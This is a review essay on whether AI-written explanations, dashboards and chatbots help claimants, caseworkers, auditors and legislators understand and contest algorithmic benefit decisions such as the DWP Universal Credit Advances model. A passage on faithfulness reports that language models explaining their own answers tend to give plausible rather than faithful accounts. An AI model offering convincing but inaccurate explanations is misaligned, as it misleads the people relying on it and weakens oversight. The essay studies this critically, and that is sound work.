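# AI-Written Explanations, Dashboards and Reports in Public Oversight: Do They Help People Understand and Check Government Decisions?

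## What is explained, to whom, and what counts as success

Explainable AI refers to methods that show people why a computer model gave a particular output, or how the model behaves in general. Public bodies use such models to decide, among other things, which benefit claims to review, and claimants have an interest in knowing the reasons. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made reasons easy to produce. They can turn a table of scores into a paragraph, answer questions about public statistics and draft official reports. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) defines a system as explainable if it gives a particular audience details or reasons that make its workings clear to them, so an explanation that satisfies a statistician can still fail a claimant.

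Irene, an invented claimant, has lost her job and applied for a benefit. Her rent is due before the first payment arrives, so she asks the agency to advance her part of that payment. A model gives her request a risk score of 65 out of 100. The agency sends every request that scores above 60 to a caseworker, who holds the money back and asks Irene for more documents.

AI can give Irene, or anyone else interested in her case, three kinds of information. The first is an explanation of the decision, in this case why her request scored 65. The second is an answer or report about government data and documents, such as how many requests the agency held back last year or what the rules say about advances. The third is a description of the system itself, including its purpose, its data, its error rates and the official responsible for it. *AI Governance Roundtable #2* (Chen, 2024) draws a similar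 distinction between explainability, which concerns the reasons for an outcome, and transparency, which concerns openness about the whole system. Even an accurate description of the agency's model would not tell Irene why she scored 65, and a good explanation of her score would not show whether the model treats older applicants worse.

A British case closely resembles Irene's. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model that estimates the probability of fraud in each request for an advance on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public description of the system from December 2025, explains that high-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The employee does not see a risk rating and does not know that a model made the referral. The department also mixes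 in requests from a control group, to guard against human bias. The drawback of this safeguard is that an employee who does not know about the score cannot explain it to anybody.

### From the score to the appeal

To explain a score, software first has to extract information from the model. Feature attribution gives each input, or "feature", a number for how far it pushed one prediction up or down. For Irene, it might start from the average score of 20, add 30 because her bank account is three weeks old, add 20 for a recent change of address, and subtract 5 for an earlier claim without problems, which gives 65. SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory, and LIME are two methods that produce such numbers. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. For example, Irene would have scored under 60 if her account had been six months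 old.

People can read these results in a dashboard or a narrative explanation. A dashboard shows charts and figures on a screen for the reader to explore, often with several kinds of explanation side by side. A narrative explanation is running text, such as a sentence telling Irene that her request needed checks mainly because she opened her bank account recently. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), an experiment with loan decisions, participants who saw counterfactuals understood the explanation less well than those who saw feature-based explanations.

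Information can be lost at every step between the score and Irene's appeal. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that an attribution only approximates what the model did, so it loses information by definition. It also covers only the model. If the caseworker held back the money because a document looked odd, even a perfect explanation of the score of 65 would not explain that decision.

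A language model that turns the numbers into prose might also drop the change of address, turn a minus into a plus, or add a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) limits the risk of such errors in a chat tool by using the language model only to interpret the reader's question and pick a method from a fixed list. Ordinary code then computes the explanation.

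Their more troubling finding is that people often draw unsupported conclusions from correct explanations. Nine interviewees looked at explanations of a model's scores for applications to raise a credit card limit. They generally understood what an explanation contained, but when asked for something it did not contain, they often made up an answer without noticing. Irene might do the same. Seeing 30 points against her new bank account, she could conclude that an older account would have brought her down to 35. The attribution does not establish that, because when a model's inputs interact, changing one also changes the effect of the others. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky because they hide details that readers need to interpret them correctly. Access to further explanations, through a dashboard or an ordinary chat explainer, did not reliably correct the mistake. In an online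 study with 316 participants, people got better at recognising unsupported conclusions when the chat tool pointed out that their question went beyond the explanation in front of them, explained why, and then supplied an explanation that could answer it.

Irene may understand the whole explanation and still have no way to challenge the decision. Contestability, a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected, depends on the agency as much as on the text. DWP offers the ordinary appeal against a declined advance but no separate process for the model, which is of limited use to someone who does not know that a model played a part. Stevens's *Risky business* describes an earlier case, in which the MP Kate Osamor told a parliamentary debate about 29 constituents whose Universal Credit the department had suspended, in the worst case for 11 months. They had received almost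 no explanation beyond some claims of suspected fraud.

### Convincing and accurate

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities that readers easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose the model scored Irene high because of her postcode, but the text she receives mentions only her new bank account. Irene and the caseworker both find this reasonable, and neither looks at the postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They think this may be the worst case, because the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

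Readers cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation matches the model. If they could, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that people's ratings of explanations measure only plausibility.

Language models make this more pressing. When they explain their own answers, the way developers train them favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024). There is also no agreed test of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes it as an open problem because researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly and so use proxies, whose results vary between tasks and models. Irene's case is somewhat easier. If a language model writes up the score of a separate, simpler risk model, an auditor can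 at least compare the text with the attribution numbers behind it, though those numbers may themselves describe the risk model poorly.

The right test for a chatbot's answer about last year's figures is truthfulness rather than faithfulness. Herrera uses "truthfulness" to mean agreement with the source document or with outside facts.

### What each reader has to be able to do

Irene has to find out that a model was involved, see which facts counted against her, notice any that are wrong and get them corrected. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) therefore treats explanations of benefit decisions as legal instruments, and presents a tool that checks an agency's explanation against a formal version of the statute's requirements. Her interests can conflict with the agency's. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, DWP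 is testing another model, which helps choose Universal Credit claims for review, and says some of the model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system.

The caseworker has to judge whether a flag is justified and overrule the model when it is wrong. To do this he needs evidence about the request, and an explanation helps him only to the extent that it directs him to evidence he can check.

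An auditor needs to look at the system as a whole, because a disparity between age groups shows up only over many cases. Even a perfect explanation of Irene's own case would not reveal it. DWP's July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), is closer to what an auditor can use. The department measured statistical disparities between groups and judged that they raised minimal concerns of discrimination, but still decided to retrain the model.

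Journalists want much the same figures but have to get them first. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* drew on an earlier internal analysis that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained under freedom of information rules. That analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department withheld seventeen fields from its public description of the Advances model, including the model's architecture and how often the department uses it.

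A legislator has to judge whether a system is worth its cost and whether the law should restrain it. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion investigators had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gives none of these figures and says that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That may be literally true, since the Advances model refers requests for an advance rather than claims, and refers them for review. But the reply does not give an MP the information needed to judge that model.

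MPs learned more about the money. In its public description, DWP presents the model as part of a response that more than halved the estimated scale of fraud on advances. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the department's top official, in a letter, put the model's direct savings at under £5m over three years, from around 7,000 rejected requests, and credited wider controls with considerably more. Both statements can be true, but only the letter gives legislators a figure to weigh against the model's cost.

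Agencies do not always decide which of these people they are writing for. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) reports that Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded it was unclear whom the city's published register of algorithms should inform.

### Four measures of success

Whether an explanation works depends on what one counts. Four measures cover most of what researchers and auditors look at:

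| Measure | How to take it | In Irene's case |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | Ask people how well they understand | Irene finds that the explanation makes sense |
| Tested understanding | Ask people to predict the model's output for a new case | Irene correctly predicts the score of a neighbour with an older account |
| Decision quality | Compare people's decisions with the right answer | The caseworker pays the advance if Irene is entitled to it |
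| Errors found or decisions corrected | Count the mistakes that people detect and the agency puts right | Irene spots a wrong date on her file and the agency reverses its decision |

The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists what user studies typically measure: task performance, whether people know when to trust the model, and self-reported understanding and trust. It does not list whether decisions were corrected, probably because laboratory studies don't involve a public agency that could reverse a decision.

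Some studies use only self-reports. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) asked its 128 participants to rate their understanding and trust, but these ratings cannot show whether they understood more than before. Other studies also give participants a task. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) asked people how well they understood the explanations and had them choose the most accurate of three models.

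The distinction matters because how well people think they understand a model can differ from how well they do on tests. In an experiment by Chromik and colleagues, summarised in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), people who had seen explanations felt that they understood a model but then predicted its decisions on new cases poorly. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes that people consistently report that counterfactuals help them, but several studies could not confirm the gain with tests. Its own experiment found no statistically significant benefit from counterfactuals that name a single value (an account six months old). Counterfactuals that name a range (any account older than six months) did better.

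Good decisions do not prove that an explanation is good either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, although they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system reached its answer. That could be enough for a caseworker, but not for Irene, who wants to dispute the reasons.

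### When more trust makes decisions worse

*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) defines trust as a person's willingness to rely on a system when something is at stake, trustworthiness as the property of the system that justifies this willingness, and reliance as what the person then does. According to *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), trust that exceeds a system's trustworthiness leads people to over-rely on it, while too little trust leads them to neglect a good system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets a stricter condition, that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trust based on a reassuring paragraph fails this condition if the paragraph would be just as reassuring about a broken model, even when the model happens to work.

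The scheme hardly fits Irene, because she cannot take her claim elsewhere. Her situation is closer to reliance without trust, which *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses. Misplaced trust is mainly a risk with the caseworker, and a small calculation shows how it arises.

Suppose he reviews 100 flagged requests, of which 20 are incorrect. That proportion is realistic. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* reports that DWP found 20 per cent of claims incorrect in its targeted reviews in 2024-25. Suppose he cannot tell sound flags from unsound ones and accepts half of each. He accepts 10 of the 20 sound flags and dismisses 40 of the 80 unsound ones, so he decides 50 requests correctly. Now suppose the agency attaches a fluent explanation to every flag, and he accepts 80 of the 100, still unable to tell them apart.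 He accepts 16 sound flags and dismisses only 16 unsound ones. His correct decisions fall to 32, and the number of people who wrongly lose their advance rises from 40 to 64.

The same rise in trust would have done good if 80 of the 100 flags had been sound, because his correct decisions would then have gone from 50 to 68. In general, if a share *p* of flags is sound and he accepts a share *a* of them indiscriminately, the share of correct decisions is *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). This grows with *a* only when *p* is above one half. (A flag that is right one time in five may still be a fair reason to look at a request. It is a poor reason to refuse one.)

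Explanations do sometimes raise acceptance of correct and incorrect decisions alike. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants, in which people who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including incorrect ones. Researchers commonly measure how often people follow a system, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026). Used alone, that measure can miss both this harm and the benefit of a better explanation. Suppose a better explanation led the caseworker to uphold 18 of the 20 sound flags and only 8 of the 80 unsound ones. He would decide 90 requests correctly but agree with the model only 26 times, about half as often as he did with no explanation.

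## A dashboard compared with a chatbot in a loan decision experiment

People can agree with a model more often without making better decisions, as an experiment on loan applications shows. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge ten applications with the help of a computer model. One group saw only the model's advice, while the others could also explore explanations of it through a dashboard or one of three chatbots. The participants were members of the public recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, not bank staff or officials. Like Irene's caseworker, though, they had a file and a model's advice in front of them and made the final decision.

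### Ten loans, decided twice

Each application listed eleven facts, including the applicant's income, the size of the loan and whether the applicant had a credit history. Participants first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy and named the three facts that had influenced them most. They then saw the model's verdict, looked at explanations if their group had any, and decided again. The first decision gives a rough idea of what each person would have done without the model.

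He and colleagues picked the cases so that the model was right about seven and wrong about three. It rejected two creditworthy applicants and approved one who was not creditworthy. In a pilot, 20 people without the model's advice got about 60 per cent of the cases right, so the model was more accurate than the average participant. Participants received £4, plus 5 pence for each correct decision.

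All the explanations came from the same five methods. Two are familiar from Irene's case: a SHAP chart of how much each fact counted, and a counterfactual. The other three were these:

- A partial dependence plot showed how the model's prediction varies in general with one fact, such as income.
- A what-if tool let participants alter the profile and see the model's new verdict.
- A decision path showed a sequence of steps leading to the verdict.

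People with the dashboard clicked on tabs to move between the five methods. The simplest chatbot presented the same material in a rule-based conversation, where people chose prepared questions from buttons and menus. Another rule-based chatbot also responded to the three facts the participant had named. Someone who had relied on income might be offered a look at how income affects the model's predictions, or get a message about how income figured in the SHAP chart. The idea comes from the computer scientist Tim Miller, who argues that a decision aid should give evidence for and against a person's judgement.

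The last chatbot ran on GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI. People could type anything, and GPT-4 chose a suitable method and wrote up the result. They sent it 1,946 messages, about 40 per cent of them based on five suggested questions. Some people asked for its opinion, such as whether the applicant was creditworthy.

### Two measures of reliance

Agreement with a model is hard to interpret, because a person might have reached the same verdict without it. He and colleagues therefore also used two measures that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, developed. Both count only cases in which the person's first decision differed from the model's advice. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, an earlier experiment with logic puzzles, give the formulas, which in words are:

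Relative AI reliance = right advice adopted ÷ (right advice adopted + right advice refused)

Relative self-reliance = wrong advice refused ÷ (wrong advice refused + wrong advice adopted)

Suppose a participant called Marek is at first right about six of the ten loans. The model is right about seven loans, and Marek is at first right about four of these and wrong about three. After seeing the model's advice, he corrects two of those three mistakes, so his relative AI reliance is 2/3, or 0.67. The model is wrong about the other three loans, and Marek is at first right about two of them. He keeps his right answer on one of those two after seeing the advice, so his relative self-reliance is 1/2, or 0.50. He finishes with seven correct decisions.

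If Marek had copied the model every time, his relative AI reliance would have been 1, his relative self-reliance 0, and his score again seven out of ten. Accuracy alone would not show that he had caught none of the model's mistakes and was therefore of no use as a safeguard.

The example also shows a weakness in the measures. People who follow advice more often will tend to score higher on the first measure and lower on the second, even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical foundation, and proposes measuring how often people follow advice separately from how well they distinguish good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, notes that research on their validity across fields is still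 limited.

### More agreement, about the same accuracy

The averages that He and colleagues report for the five groups are these:

| Group | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Rule-based chatbot | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Chatbot that takes up the user's criteria | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
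| GPT-4 chatbot | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group scored below the 0.70 it would have reached by copying the model. In all four groups with explanations, agreement with the model rose significantly and resistance to wrong advice fell significantly. Resistance fell furthest with the GPT-4 chatbot, where it was significantly lower than with the dashboard, but He and colleagues report no significant difference between the GPT-4 chatbot and the two rule-based ones. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the language model from that of chatting.

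Explanations also seem to have helped people adopt correct advice, but the evidence is weaker. He and colleagues were testing several hypotheses, so they set the significance threshold at 0.0125 instead of the usual 0.05, and this result (*p* = 0.026) does not meet it. Schemmer and colleagues had found a more favourable pattern in an earlier experiment. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), explanations in that experiment affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance.

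Relative self-reliance rests on at most three cases per person, so a useful check is to count how many of the model's three errors people decided correctly. Because everyone saw the same ten applications, the average per person can be calculated from average accuracy and agreement as (10 × (accuracy − agreement) + 3) ÷ 2. It was 0.9 without explanations, 0.45 with the dashboard and 0.2 with the GPT-4 chatbot. Each of these groups had 61 members and so faced 183 model errors in total. People overruled the model, or stuck to their own view, in roughly 55 of those cases without explanations, 27 with the dashboard and 12 with GPT-4.

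Accuracy held up because people did better where the model was right. Without explanations they decided 5.3 of those seven cases correctly, and with the GPT-4 chatbot 6.1. An agency could not count on gains and losses cancelling out like this if its model were wrong more often. By the same arithmetic, people with the GPT-4 chatbot accepted 87 per cent of the model's right verdicts and 93 per cent of its wrong ones, against 76 and 70 per cent without explanations. If Irene's caseworker accepted flags at these rates and only 20 of his 100 flags were sound, he would decide about 39 correctly without explanations and about 23 with the chatbot. (A real caseworker would probably notice so many bad flags and grow more sceptical, so the size of this drop should not be taken literally.)

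The chatbot that used people's own criteria was meant to make them think harder, but He and colleagues found no significant difference in trust or appropriate reliance between it and the simpler rule-based version. A likely reason is that it told people where their criteria differed from the model's, which doesn't show who is right.

### The abstract and the tests

The tests run by He and colleagues give little support for their abstract's claims that a conversational interface can lead to better understanding and higher trust than a dashboard.

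He and colleagues measured perceived understanding with questionnaire items, such as whether the explanations had improved participants' grasp of the influential facts. The ratings did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two rule-based chatbots, and the researchers conclude that the results do not support their hypothesis about understanding. They also measured understanding objectively by comparing the three facts that participants named as decisive with the model's SHAP ranking. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse on this test than the dashboard group and both other chatbot groups.

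The objective score is a questionable test of understanding, since it is higher when people decide on the same grounds as the model. A participant who understood the model's criteria perfectly but thought them foolish would name other facts and score badly. Still, the people who talked to GPT-4 agreed with the model's verdicts as often as the other groups did, yet their reasons matched the model's least. This may be partly because they opened the partial dependence plots, which show how one fact generally affects the model's verdicts, only 3.6 times on average, compared with 13.5 and 14.1 times in the rule-based groups. The fixed order of the menus may have steered people in those groups to the plots.

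The trust questionnaire had three scales, covering the system's reliability and competence, how understandable and predictable it seemed, and trust in general. Only the scale for understandability and predictability showed a significant effect. People with the dashboard or a rule-based chatbot gave higher ratings on it than people with no explanation, but the dashboard and the chatbots did not differ significantly. He and colleagues nevertheless count this as partial support for their hypothesis, because the chatbot averages were marginally higher. The GPT-4 group tended to report less trust than the other groups with explanations, but not significantly so. An agency that chose between these interfaces by asking users how much they trusted the system would not have learned which interface's users were least resistant to wrong advice.

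Other researchers have repeated the favourable account of the experiment. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) reports higher engagement and trust with the GPT-4 chatbot, though the difference in engagement was not significant. The chatbot groups also took longer, averaging 62 minutes with GPT-4 and 45 to 52 with the rule-based chatbots, against 34 with the dashboard and 22 with no explanations. Yet Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, cite the experiment as evidence that conversation reduces the time people need to find information.

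### Did people only think they understood?

To explain the overreliance, He and colleagues propose an illusion of explanatory depth, a term Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used in 2002 for people's tendency to believe they understand how something works better than they do. On this hypothesis, exploring explanations makes people feel that they have checked the model's reasoning, so they follow the model when they should not. Fluent prose from a language model would strengthen that feeling without helping people check the reasoning.

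This is plausible, and it fits the earlier experiment by Chromik and colleagues, in which people felt that they understood a model and then predicted its decisions poorly. But He and colleagues did not test it directly, and their evidence is correlational. People who said that the explanations had improved their understanding resisted wrong advice less (a correlation of −0.29), but so did people who scored well on the objective test (−0.30). If an illusion of understanding caused the overreliance, people who really understood should have resisted wrong advice more.

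The flaw in the objective score may explain this. People who decide on the same grounds as the model tend to share its errors as well as its correct decisions, and those with high scores were more accurate overall. So the correlation neither refutes nor supports the hypothesis.

A simpler explanation also fits the data. Participants who reported more general trust in automated systems rated their own understanding higher and resisted wrong advice less. Perhaps some people tend both to give high ratings and to accept advice, without any illusion of understanding. Another possible explanation for the GPT-4 chatbot results is that some participants asked it for its opinion on the loan and may have treated it as a second adviser that agreed with the first.

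A direct test would compare how well people think they understand the model with a sound measure of how well they actually do, such as predicting its output for new applicants. Researchers could then check whether the gap between the two predicts who accepts wrong advice. A better test would also ask some participants to explain the model's reasoning in their own words before their final decision. If the hypothesis is right, those who find they cannot explain it should become less likely to accept wrong advice.

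### How much weight the experiment can bear

The comparison with GPT-4 is less reliable than the other results. He and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analyses for the other four groups and randomly assigned people to them. They added and recruited the GPT-4 group afterwards, so its members could differ from the others in ways that random assignment would have evened out. GPT-4 is also an old model. A newer one might explain the results better or persuade people more effectively, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

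Some participants also had no chance to show resistance to wrong advice, because their first answers were wrong in all three cases where the model erred. If people have a 60 per cent chance of judging each of those cases correctly, about 6 per cent of them will get all three wrong. With a 40 per cent chance, about 22 per cent will. For these participants, relative self-reliance is zero divided by zero. He and colleagues do not state how they scored them, but they published their data and code as *User Interaction Dataset associated with IUI 2025 paper* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), so others can check. A score of zero would make resistance look weaker than it was. The count of model errors worked out above does not depend on the scoring and also falls by half or more, so the scoring probably affects the size of the drop but not whether there was one.

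It is unclear how far the results apply to officials. The participants had little at stake and knew only eleven facts about each applicant. Caseworkers have training and can request documents or call the claimant, so they should be better at finding errors, though a heavy caseload would probably make them miss more.

### Later experiments

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) appears to closely replicate the loan experiment and gives identical results on several measures. The paper reports that 57 people reviewed 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones, 14 of them correct, with no explanations, a dashboard or a chatbot built on a Llama language model. Relative self-reliance was 0.57 with no explanations, 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the chatbot, exactly as in the loan experiment. The averages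 for agreement, switching and relative AI reliance also match to the second decimal, as do all the standard deviations and the test statistics.

Two separate experiments with different tasks, people and numbers of groups would almost never match like this. The test statistics are also suspiciously large, since the same averages and spreads should give much smaller values for 57 people than for 306. Unless Nguyen and colleagues can explain the match, their paper should not count as independent evidence.

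Other experiments support parts of the result. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off without a chatbot. Explanations that included examples made people more likely to adopt right advice than feature-based explanations did, but people who saw them were less likely to resist wrong advice than people given no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language did not help people catch errors, but they did not halve the share caught either. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without the explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

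*SimXAI* (2026) provides evidence against the finding that people understand less with a language model than with a rule-based chatbot. It replaced the conversational part of an older explanation chatbot with a language model, and users performed significantly better on their tasks and rated the interaction more highly. The comparison did not include a dashboard. The software also does not check the underlying explanations, so a faithful summary of a misleading explanation would still mislead users.

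Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, gave five people with healthcare backgrounds both a dashboard and a chatbot for the same heart disease model. As in the chat tool of Xuan and colleagues, the chatbot's language model only selects a method. In this chatbot, fixed templates display the output. Participants found the chatbot easier to start using, and liked that the dashboard showed the general pattern and the individual patient side by side. All three interviewees wanted a combination of the two. A sample of five is large enough to help improve a design but too small to show whether it prevents errors.

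Lomo and Singh (2025) expect dialogue to help people reject incorrect advice, but their short paper, *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance*, presents a plan and has no results yet. The most useful independent evidence so far comes from Kruschel and colleagues, who directly tested whether people could find a model's weak spots. They deliberately trained a model on too little data so that it made visible mistakes in predicting bicycle rentals, such as higher demand in strong wind. All 42 participants saw plots of how each factor affected the predictions. In half the conditions, they could also get help from a chatbot built on a language model, and in the other half from a fixed page of questions and answers. After a practice round with feedback, participants made predictions and took a test without this help.

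The chatbot made no significant difference. Its users answered 50 per cent of the questions about the model correctly, against 47 per cent for those with the fixed page. The chatbot users identified 34 per cent of the regions where the model went badly wrong, against 31 per cent for the other group and 17 per cent expected from guessing. Both groups predicted rentals better than the model did, though common sense about cycling and weather may account for much of that. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change the results. That is too confident, because a study with about 20 people in each group would probably detect only a large effect. They plan a full study that adds a group with no assistance, which would show whether either kind of help lets people find more errors than they would from the plots and feedback alone.

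## Written explanations added to charts

A public body that publishes charts of its model's behaviour can put a paragraph of text beside each one, which is cheaper than offering a chatbot. Language models can write these paragraphs in seconds. The best evidence that the paragraphs help comes from two studies, one of how well people feel they understand and one of how well they answer questions.

### A dot for every request

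Suppose Irene's agency publishes a SHAP summary chart of the 5,000 requests for advances that its model scored last year. Each row stands for one input, such as the age of the bank account, with the most influential input at the top. A row contains 5,000 dots, one per request. Dots are further to the right if the input raised the request's score and further to the left if it lowered the score. Red dots stand for high values of the input and blue dots for low ones. Dots pile up where the input had a similar effect on many requests.

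In the top row, the blue dots lie mostly on the right, because new accounts raise the score. Irene might well take red for danger and think the red requests are suspicious, but they come from people with old accounts, whose scores went down. *InstaSHAP* (2025) criticises this use of colour, because other SHAP charts use the same red and blue for positive and negative influence. It suggests removing the colour, or replacing the dots with a single number for their spread. Irene also cannot tell which dot is hers.

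*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), which proposed the summary chart, included a test in which 34 people divided the credit for a predicted disease risk between fever and cough. The most popular division matched the SHAP values. This supports the way SHAP assigns credit but does not show that people can read the chart. According to *CLE-SH* (2024), medical experts can find summary charts hard to interpret, and mixed colours can hide the pattern even for highly ranked inputs.

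Charts of a single decision are simpler, with one bar per input, but people struggle with them too. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), eight participants found SHAP charts very confusing, one of them because of "too many bars and numbers". The software also drew long bars even when every contribution was small, so a reader who overlooked the scale could think every input mattered a lot. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts who assessed explanations against European data protection law disagreed about whether a SHAP chart helped or misled, and one called it "too difficult for me".

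In an online study by Xuan and colleagues, 54 people saw bar charts for credit applicants with a brief note on what the charts show. They answered correctly 67.6 per cent of the time on the four questions that the chart could answer. For the other six, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". Their score of 49.3 per cent on all ten questions implies that they gave that response only about 37 per cent of the time on those six.

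Specialists who took part in *XALIGN* (2026) also had trouble. They could see which inputs were important but found it harder to work out why the model had made a particular prediction. They suggested adding a plain-language summary for people without a background in explainable AI.

### Higher ratings with the text

Mario Truss, Marc Schmitt and Stefan Feuerriegel tested that idea in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*. They took seven charts from published work, produced with five explanation methods. The charts covered predictions about people's occupations, credit risk, heart attacks, bicycle rentals, mortality, manufacturing quality and faulty circuit boards. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, an image of each chart and a description of the prediction model behind it. GPT-5.6 Sol explained in writing what the prediction model does, how to read the chart and what the chart shows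 in this instance.

Truss and colleagues recruited 128 participants through Prolific in August 2026 for a preregistered experiment. Each participant saw all seven charts twice, once with the texts and once without. Half saw the bare charts first, and half saw the versions with texts first. After each chart, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they understood how the model works and that they trusted its prediction. The researchers had already run the experiment in October 2025 with 63 other people and texts by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

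| | Main study (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Earlier sample (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 128 | 63 |
| Rise in perceived understanding | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Rise in perceived trust | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Median time on a page without text | 21.4 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| Median time on a page with text | 22.7 seconds | 41.1 seconds |

Perceived understanding rose for all seven charts. The SHAP summary chart, about manufacturing quality, had the lowest rating without text (3.11) and one of the largest gains (0.41). People who seldom used explainable AI tools gained most on both ratings. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) similarly reports that lay people benefited most from text written for their background and that experts cared less about it. However, the main study had few complete beginners, since 59 per cent of participants said they used explainable AI tools at least weekly.

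The gain also varied a lot between participants. The median participant's average rating rose by only 0.14 on each measure, the equivalent of raising one of seven ratings by a single point. About a quarter of participants rated their understanding lower with the texts than without them.

The reading times suggest that people did not learn a lot from the texts. The text about the circuit board has roughly 200 words, which would take most people most of a minute to read. At least half of the participants in the main study spent under 15 seconds on that page, including the time to enter their ratings. Yet this chart had the largest rise in perceived understanding (0.53). A glance at the text may have been enough to make people feel better informed. People in the earlier sample spent nearly twice as long on pages with text, so they probably read more of it.

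The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on understanding. Truss and colleagues compared the two halves of the sample after the first round, when each person had seen only one version of the charts. Perceived understanding was again 0.35 higher with the texts, but trust was only 0.10 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.40). This comparison is too imprecise to rule out the full effect, but it is the more relevant one for an agency because visitors to a public dashboard also usually see only one version.

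Seeing both versions may also have led people to guess the experiment's purpose. The researchers did vary the order in which people saw them. *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability* (2025) also reports better ratings for chatbot text than for a SHAP chart, but everyone in that study saw the chart first, so practice may explain some of the difference.

### From understanding to trust

Truss and colleagues also examined whether the texts raised trust by raising understanding. They used a mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that occurs through an intermediate variable, here understanding, from the rest of the effect.

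They began by subtracting each participant's average rating without texts from the average with texts. Across participants, perceived understanding rose by 0.351 and trust by 0.255. They then looked at whether the same people showed both increases. If one person's understanding rating rose by a point more than another's, that person's trust rating tended to rise by 0.682 points more. Multiplying this figure by the average rise in understanding gives the part of the trust gain that runs through understanding:

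0.351 × 0.682 ≈ 0.239

That leaves 0.255 − 0.239 = 0.016, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. To measure the uncertainty in the 0.239, the researchers drew 10,000 new samples from their participants and recalculated it for each. The middle 95 per cent of the results lay between 0.115 and 0.380.

Nearly all of the gain in trust went together with a gain in perceived understanding. The calculation does not show which caused the other, because the researchers controlled who saw a text but not how well people felt they understood it. If trust came first, the published averages and spreads imply that it accounts for about 0.22 of the 0.35 rise in perceived understanding. A good general impression of the page could also have raised both ratings. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not establish a causal mechanism, and that a logical-sounding text may have created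 an illusion of understanding.

### Was the extra trust deserved?

Truss and colleagues did not compare the effect of the same kind of text on trust in a sound model and a deliberately broken one, so their experiment cannot show whether the models deserved the extra trust. The text might have raised trust in a broken model just as much.

They also asked no questions with right answers about the charts, apart from attention checks, so participants never had to use their understanding. This matters because people tend to rate their understanding lower once they have had to use it, according to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies.

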